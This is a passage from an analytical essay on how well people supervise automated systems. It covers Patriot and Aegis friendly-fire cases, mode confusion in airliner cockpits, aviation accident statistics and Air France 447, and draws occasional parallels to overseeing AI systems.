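- Failures were survivable for the enterprise, if not for the people in them. A carrier could lose a jet and its crew, and the Navy could still redesign the next one.
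- Someone close to the work had authority to stop it. Flight Safety Australia reports that even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier deck can suspend launches, and that nobody punishes a sailor for a mistaken suspension.

*1976-1985 Introduction The Ten Commandments of the Landing Signal Officer* reprints a Navy lieutenant's 1980 account of an incident that shows several of these conditions. A Phantom pilot had not flown at night for 17 days because his squadron was short of spare parts. His first night approach to the carrier failed, and as he came round again he misread his altimeter by 1,000 feet and began descending towards the sea. He had landed successfully by day only hours before, so a short gap in night flying was enough to affect his performance. The signal officers saw his lights sinking and warned him in time to climb.

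The first four conditions closely match a well-known account of when people can trust an expert's intuition. Over their careers, Gary Klein had studied experts who made good decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had shown how professionals go wrong. They tried to settle their differences in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and agreed that an intuitive judgment deserves trust if the environment is predictable and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

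Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognise babies who were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stockbrokers who pick individual shares fail the first condition. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that nobody should trust their judgment, because the situation is too turbulent to support intuition.

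Operators can learn to predict how a system will behave when the machine is stable, its physics are known, and they get frequent practice and quick feedback. This helps explain why carrier pilots become so good at landing. But skill learned this way can fail outside the conditions in which it was learned. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to rely on the pressuriser level, which was a reliable sign in normal running but became misleading once the valve stuck open.

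The Washington controllers, by contrast, got quick feedback on whether each helicopter had passed safely but very little on how close the system was to a collision. If an arrangement has a one in 100,000 chance of disaster each time it is used, someone who uses it 10,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing one. Only pooled records of near misses could have revealed the risk, and someone still had to act on them.

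Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern whether a person's judgment is good, while the last two on the list concern what happens when it isn't. An organisation that can survive failures gets the chance to correct its experts, and one that lets a junior sailor stop a launch can use good judgment from whoever has it. Neither substitutes for the other. The Navy survived its losses throughout the 1950s and learned from them, but people died in them.

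An operator's confidence does not show whether these conditions hold. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he still felt he understood each candidate. People who work with an AI system every day may also come to feel that they understand it, and they would need a record of their correct and mistaken judgments to find out whether they do.

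## Air defence: how Patriot and Aegis crews shot down the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have little chance to build such a record. They may watch a radar display for months without firing, then have a minute or less to decide whether an approaching object is a missile or one of their own aircraft. Some of the best-documented mistakes involve two American systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which defends warships. In both, a computer tracks and labels objects in the air while people supervise it. Soldiers call an attack on their own or allied forces fratricide.

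### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

Patriot's semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar weapons for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable in Safeguard because the Army would have used it only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

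When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for people to run step by step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley says this apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence. He also urged developers to be cautious about automatic mode, without effect. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

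### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent a signal asking the object to identify itself, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

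The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains what had gone wrong with the checks:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world. A descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio challenges, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The likeliest cause was a power failure, and the cockpit did not display every such failure.
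- The Patriot could send encrypted challenges, but it did not have the codes for the unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about one minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may measure different intervals. The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

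In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for autonomous weapons, attributes the accident to the failure of three independent safeguards: the computer's classification, the IFF system and the human operator. He argues that the crew could have coped with one or two of these failures. But the safeguards were less independent than he suggests. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so when the crew challenged the aircraft, they mostly repeated a test the computer had already used. They then based their decision on what the computer displayed. A single broken transponder therefore weakened all three safeguards, which makes this largely a common-cause failure.

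Scharre also blames automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The crew accepted the label, but they had very little other evidence. US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). McCarthy (2013) compares the two crews' actions in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. The airmen had checked their IFF switches and the soldiers had asked for identification, but neither check revealed the fault.

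### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Eleven days later, on 2 April, this arrangement contributed to the death of a US Navy pilot. Hawley's 2017 account gives the sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
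2. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them prepared to fire.
3. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on an F/A-18 that happened to be nearby.

Central Command gave a different account of how the incident began. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it found that a battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the headquarters had then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these accidents.

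If Hawley is right about the order, the officer experienced mode confusion, a false belief about which mode an automated system is in and so what it will do next. The new precaution also made this error easier to make, because "ready" now amounted to "fire". This resembles Sagan's cases of safeguards that created new dangers. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and says the board judged the officer with hindsight.

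Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, whereas people noticed the problem and stopped it. However, their first attempt failed. After the second loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This ended the fratricides. It also took Patriot out of action, because there is often too little time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, but fortunately Iraq had none left to fire.

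### Why a low error rate was still dangerous

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an 18 percent fratricide rate that the Army found unacceptable. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that Patriot destroyed all nine missiles, while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

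Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board put at about 4,000 friendly sorties for each hostile missile. The system wrongly engaged only about one in 20,000 of these flights, but there were so many that it still made two deadly mistakes, compared with only nine correct engagements.

Let N be the number of friendly flights, M the number of hostile missiles, and e the chance that Patriot engages a given friendly flight. If Patriot engages every hostile missile, the expected number of mistakes is Ne, and the share of engagements that are mistakes is about

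Ne / (Ne + M).

With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, the results are:

| Chance of engaging a friendly flight | Expected friendly aircraft engaged | Share of all engagements |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual rate) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

Keeping mistakes to 1 percent of engagements would require an error rate of about one in 450,000. This figure understates the difficulty, because several batteries could each see the same aircraft more than once. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

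If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, with the same number of flights and the same error rate, only about 0.2 percent of Patriot's engagements would have been mistakes. The board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. Success against heavy attacks would therefore have been a poor guide to how the system would perform among many friendly aircraft.

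The calculation also shows how much can depend on the operator. Suppose the computer labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. The crews would then see 41 false alarms and nine real missiles. If they always accepted the computer's label, they would shoot at all 41 friendly aircraft. To lose only two aircraft and still shoot at all nine missiles, they would have to reject 39 of the false alarms.

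These numbers are invented, since the 18 percent figure counts only engagements, not the false alarms that crews rejected. But false alarms did occur. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent time with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the battery's display showed incoming missiles that did not exist and sometimes labelled American aircraft as missiles. Scharre also mentions that, soon after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

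The type of alarm also matters. All nine real missiles were ballistic, so one of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles was a mistake. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case can't establish a rate, but it supports the British inquiry's view that the computer's criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

People who monitor AI systems for rare, serious misbehaviour may also find that most of their alarms are false, because real cases are so few. Barak's plan for detecting misuse can work despite many false alarms, but a Patriot crew has to act on an alarm before anyone can investigate it.

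### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent several months reading the inquiries, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

They traced the problem to the design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Units also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in fixed routines. An Army inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and judged the weapon too lethal for crews with so little training.

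The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". This is compatible with Hawley's diagnosis, because the Army course they had completed concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on false alarms. Crews who are good at drills may also believe they are ready for combat, much as Kahneman felt sure of his assessments of officer candidates even though they were useless.

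*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) says that people have meaningful oversight only if they actually direct the automation, and that a decision to fire must come from conscious problem-solving, not from accepting the system's recommendation. A person with the authority to stop a launch may therefore still lack meaningful oversight of it. Hawley later wrote that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

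His diagnosis seems to give some reason for optimism, because an army can improve its training. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults from the war. Fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, according to Hawley's 2007 report. However, the unit had trained badly for the test, so the result does not show how crews with good training would have done.

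The Army came to accept that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, that crews still changed jobs before they became truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. By then he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. He called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Because the Army never gave its crews the training he had recommended, the Patriot evidence alone cannot fully support his pessimism.

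### The Vincennes and the Navy's reforms

The Navy's disaster came 15 years before the Army's. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 approached. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists several errors in the Pentagon's first account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and had stayed inside the corridor. The ship's radar data were correct. According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, the sailors misread them under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to the captain,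 Will Rogers.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* shows how a correct reading could mislead. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was at first 4474. Another American warship, the USS Sides, had given the airliner a different number. When the computer matched the two tracks, it kept the number from the Sides and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending, which was true of the Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines this swap as a possible explanation for the confusion about whether the airliner was climbing.

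The crew made mistakes, but the numbering made one of them easy to make. This is compatible with Ding's argument in *Machine Failing* that such errors begin in software developed with too little input from its users.

The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture. Sagan warned that redundancy can have this effect.

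In August the Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The Navy then reformed how its crews trained for and used Aegis. Dietterich, citing Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), writes that the Navy adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations on Aegis cruisers. Both writers treat this as a model for other automated systems. Dietterich gives no accident figures, and a low number of accidents would be hard to interpret because most Aegis crews spent the following decades without an enemy firing at them and so had few chances to repeat the mistake.

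The Army was slow to learn from the Navy. Patriot had much in common with Aegis, but Hawley and his colleagues found no mention of the Vincennes in two decades of documents about the human side of Patriot. The Army tested a new command post, modelled partly on the one in an Aegis cruiser, only after Patriot crews had shot down friendly aircraft.

### The Gettysburg

The Red Sea was a hard test of the reforms. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships there since late 2023. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Within about a minute, it fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted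 a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describe a series of faults. The Gettysburg's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night. Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar plane that might have helped was also having radar trouble.

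The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group for only seven of the 45 days before the accident. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the staff had not sent the air-defence plan to every unit involved. After the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. A strike-group official told investigators that the group had practised together for two days before the deployment, working through a list of exercises without time to correct what went wrong.

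A jet approaching a carrier is probably one of its own, but people on the Gettysburg mistakenly thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. That would have made anything still approaching hostile or at least suspicious. The computer system listed the jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had needed to remember how many friendly aircraft were in the sky, the Gettysburg's crew believed there were none.

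Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's battle watch took almost five minutes after the first report of a launch to order a ceasefire. The investigators concluded that the captain had lost his understanding of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" as one cause, meaning subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough.

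These failures are almost the opposite of the practices Dietterich describes. On the Gettysburg, faulty equipment stayed in use without the watch knowing, nobody had a reliable picture of the situation, and calls to stop went unheard or unheeded. Because the practices were missing, La Porte and his colleagues could treat the accident as support for their theory. But it counts against the claim that the Navy's reforms had made those practices permanent.

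Better habits alone might not have prevented the accident, because the Navy found that the IFF problem came partly from software faults across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million since the accident to correct faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. These changes may make future crews safer, but it will take time in combat or realistic exercises to find out whether they work.

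Not every fratricide is a failure of automation. People misidentified aircraft long before computers labelled them. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. To judge whether automation makes such errors more or less common, investigators would need to compare error rates per friendly aircraft encountered, with and without automation, in similar fighting. The Patriot figures provide one such rate for one war, but there is no similar rate to compare it with.

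### Whether mastery lasts

The air-defence cases suggest that an organisation's mastery of a system can fade quite quickly. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for the previous 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used, but here the Army had also chosen not to practise them.

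The Truman, a Nimitz-class carrier like those the Berkeley group studied, had three accidents between February and May 2025. In February it hit a merchant ship, a collision that investigators called avoidable. In April a jet fell from its hangar as the ship turned to evade a missile, mainly because the jet's brakes failed. In May it lost another jet when an arresting cable failed during a landing. Fleet Forces Command attributes the cable failure partly to poor maintenance, too few people and insufficient training. Nobody died, and flying resumed within hours of the last accident, so the crew still showed some of the resilience that the Berkeley researchers admired.

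The Gettysburg was one of more than 30 Navy surface warships that took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, so this case doesn't show that the whole Navy had forgotten what it learned after 1988. The ship's crew had trained so little with the group that they may never have reached the standard the reformers intended. In that case, the Navy still had the knowledge but had failed to pass it on to them.

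Turnover makes this a recurring problem. If a third of a unit's people left every year, only about 30 percent of those who learned from an accident would remain after three years, and fewer than 1 percent after 12. Their successors would have to learn from training, but a long period without accidents gives commanders reasons to cut it. After the 1991 war, in which Patriot had apparently done well, the Army gave Patriot operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people, and the effects became clear only when the next war began.

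## Glass cockpits: mode confusion and a falling accident rate

Patriot and Aegis crews rarely fire their weapons in combat, but airline pilots supervise automation on almost every flight and return to simulators regularly. Since the early 1980s they have worked with glass cockpits, which are built around computer displays and flight-management automation instead of separate dials. If supervisors mainly need practice, these pilots should be among the best. Researchers have repeatedly found that pilots misunderstand their automation, yet flying became much safer over the same period.

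### Modes that change without a command

A flight-management system can fly an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. Pilots can type in the whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, or turn knobs on a panel to set one target at a time, such as a heading or an altitude. Each method of control is a mode, with its own rules for thrust, speed and levelling off. Pilots may have five or more ways to change altitude.

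The same action can have different results in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares this to a universal remote control. Someone tries to switch on the DVD player but switches off the television, because the remote is in television mode.

Unlike a remote, an aircraft can also change modes by itself. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects a climb so steep that the aircraft begins to lose speed, the system switches to a mode that protects the airspeed and stops holding the chosen rate of climb. A pilot who misses the small text showing the switch no longer knows what the aircraft will do next. This is mode confusion, the error that Hawley attributes to the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready".

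Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain how such a change contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle, the nose drops to maintain speed, and the system does not apply height limits in the programmed route. One of three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, because the system had by then switched itself to a levelling-off mode. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was that close to the earlier altitude. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

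### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned to follow a precise radio beam towards one end of the runway, then circle and land from the other direction. Departing traffic would have delayed them, so they accepted radar guidance to a simpler approach. It gave no vertical guidance, so they had to set the descent themselves, with less time to prepare.

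The pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots set angles and vertical speeds with the same knob and read them in the same small window, and a button switched between the two modes. The window showed "−3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" for 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so an aircraft in the wrong mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

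The Air Inter aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. Both pilots were busy correcting its position to the left or right of the approach path, and neither noticed how fast it was losing height. About a minute after the descent began, it hit a wooded ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

The French commission of inquiry thought the pilots had probably confused the modes or dialled in the wrong value, but it could not prove this or entirely rule out a fault in the panel. So Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of a situation, lists the crash as only a possible mode error. Other defences were also weak, since neither pilot had 200 hours on the A320 and the airline had not fitted the aircraft with a ground-proximity warning. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds with four digits, so that a pilot would see "−3300". This made the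 two numbers hard to confuse without requiring pilots to be more careful.

### What pilots could not predict

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, wanted to know how common such misunderstandings were among pilots who had not crashed. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Experience seemed to help, as 42 percent of pilots who had flown another glass cockpit reported surprises, compared with 72 percent of those who had not.

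These figures could be too high, because pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. However, the researcher Earl Wiener had earlier found that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still being surprised.

In one incident the pilots described, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

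A questionnaire cannot reveal gaps in knowledge that pilots don't know they have, so Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor gave them routine tasks and some unusual ones, while an observer recorded what they did and asked what they expected the system to do.

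Most pilots managed the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on the unusual ones:

- Sixteen of the 20 gave an incomplete procedure for aborting a take-off at 40 knots. They would have pulled the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push them forward again. Three remembered the missing step when prompted.
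- Only five could name both of the main mode indications they should see during the take-off run.
- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the landing signals, as they might have to do to avoid another aircraft.
- When the signal that guides the descent failed, some took several minutes to notice that its indicator had disappeared, although they were looking at the display.

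The aborted take-off result may overstate the danger, because some pilots said they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt that they would have, since a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them.

The study is small, but it shows a limit to learning from daily work. A pilot can fly for years with a few familiar modes and switch to a simpler one when something puzzling happens. This is a reasonable way to stay safe, but it gives the pilot little feedback on what the other modes do. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

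### Two reviews, 17 years apart

In April 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people, after its crew and autopilot took conflicting actions. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a team to study the wider problem. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (FAA, 1996) concludes that the problem was not confined to one manufacturer, airline or region. The aviation journalist Learmount reported the team's finding that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what their automation could do and how it behaved. The team also criticised pilots' training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

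The team made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. In another article, Learmount quotes the team's warning about "economic pressures that inhibit making changes" when there is no strong link to an accident.

A joint group of regulators, companies and researchers, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), later checked what had changed. Regulators had updated their rules for automatic flight systems, manufacturers paid more attention to human performance, and many airlines put more emphasis on modes in training. But the group judged these remedies for mode confusion "only partially successful". In the 26 accidents it reviewed, all later than the first report, it found:

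| Factor identified by investigators | Share of accidents |
|---|---:|
| Errors in selecting a mode | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | About 25% |
| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Errors in flying by hand | Over 60% |

These shares do not apply to accidents in general, because the group chose cases that involved the systems it was studying. The group was also not wholly independent of the earlier research, since Sarter and Woods were both members. But it included people from Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

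Some airlines had tried to prevent mode confusion by having pilots call out every mode change, but trained observers on ordinary flights found that crews who made the callouts correctly could still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what a mode would do, which took more knowledge than the standard procedures required. Several airlines told the group they had concentrated so much on modes that they had neglected the broader task of watching where the aircraft was going.

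The review also contains evidence in the pilots' favour. Observers had recorded more than 9,000 flights, and only about one in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it. Equipment malfunctioned on about 20 percent of normal flights, and pilots routinely dealt with the problem. Accident files rarely include such cases, so a study based only on those files would underestimate how often human supervision works.

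Mode confusion has persisted. In July 2013, two months before the second review was published, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a sea wall at San Francisco, killing three people. The NTSB found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control and believed it was still working. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey, describes automation surprises as a continuing safety concern. Barshi, citing work as recent as 2024, writes that people "continue to struggle with the supervisory role".

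### The falling accident rate

Pilots' persistent confusion did not stop flying from becoming safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each:

| Generation | First in service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
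| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
| 3 | 1980 | Glass cockpits and flight-management systems | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with built-in limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers receive the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces. They can normally block a command that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far.

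The eightfold drop in the accident rate from the second generation to the third can't be credited to glass cockpits alone, because it compares different decades. Engines, simulators and warning systems also improved over that time, and Airbus attributes much of the progress to regulation, training and safety culture.

Comparing the third and fourth generations avoids that problem, because both rates cover the ten years to 2025. Fourth-generation aircraft had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight. But the airlines that can afford the newest aircraft may also have better training and stricter regulators. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

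The rates also depend on which accidents are counted. Airbus left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 in India, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. It counted three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives the airline association's count as eight in 38.7 million, including the Indian crash. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, more than in any earlier year, so a ten-year rate of 0.04 represents fewer than ten fatal accidents, and adding one would visibly change it.

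The types of accident that declined are better evidence that the technology helped. Navigation displays and terrain warnings were meant to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the rate of such fatal accidents was 87 percent lower in third-generation aircraft than in second-generation ones. Fly-by-wire limits were meant to prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal accidents of that type was 91 percent lower in the fourth generation than in the third, and that fourth-generation aircraft had none in the last decade. Better safety culture alone would probably not produce such a close match between each device and the accidents it was designed to prevent.

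Loss of control is one of the most likely results when a pilot misunderstands the automation, yet it has become rarest in the aircraft with the most automation. This counts against the expectation that confused supervisors would make automated aircraft more dangerous overall.

### No measured gain in light aircraft

Glass cockpits did not bring the same benefit to private flying. The NTSB's 2010 study *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* compared more than 8,000 small piston-engined aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, some with glass cockpits and others with conventional dials. The glass-cockpit aircraft had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate, and the NTSB found no significant improvement in safety.

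Owners used the glass-cockpit aircraft more for long trips, often alone and in poor weather, while flying schools used the conventional ones more for short lessons with an instructor aboard. Crashes on training flights are often minor, which may explain part of the difference in fatal accidents. The study therefore does not show that the displays made flying more dangerous. But if displays alone made flying much safer, a comparison this large should probably have shown some sign of it.

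The NTSB put much of its emphasis on training. An airline pilot must qualify on each type of aircraft, train regularly in a simulator, and fly with a second pilot who can catch mistakes. A private pilot could move from dials to a glass cockpit with far less preparation, and the FAA's written tests did not cover the new displays. Glass-cockpit systems also differed between manufacturers, especially in how they behaved when a sensor failed. The NTSB recommended equipment-specific training and more use of simulators.

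If the NTSB is right, airlines got more from glass cockpits partly because they had an organisation to teach people to use them. That supports the high-reliability researchers' view, and it is a reason to worry about AI systems that companies release to the public with little or no training for users.

### Air France 447 and the skills that fade

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the fly-by-wire system dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, stalled, and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

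The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never showed any sign of recognising the stall. The warning later became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning returned. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

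*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested Bainbridge's prediction that automation destroys manual skill, which people often cite this accident to prove. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

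Air France 447 fits these results better than it fits a simple loss of hand-eye skill. Lowering the nose takes little dexterity, but the crew had to understand that the aircraft had stalled. Still, a simulator study of 16 pilots cannot settle the question. The 2013 review cites a study by Veillette and colleagues (1995) that found significant differences in how pilots of more and less automated aircraft handled the controls, particularly in abnormal conditions.

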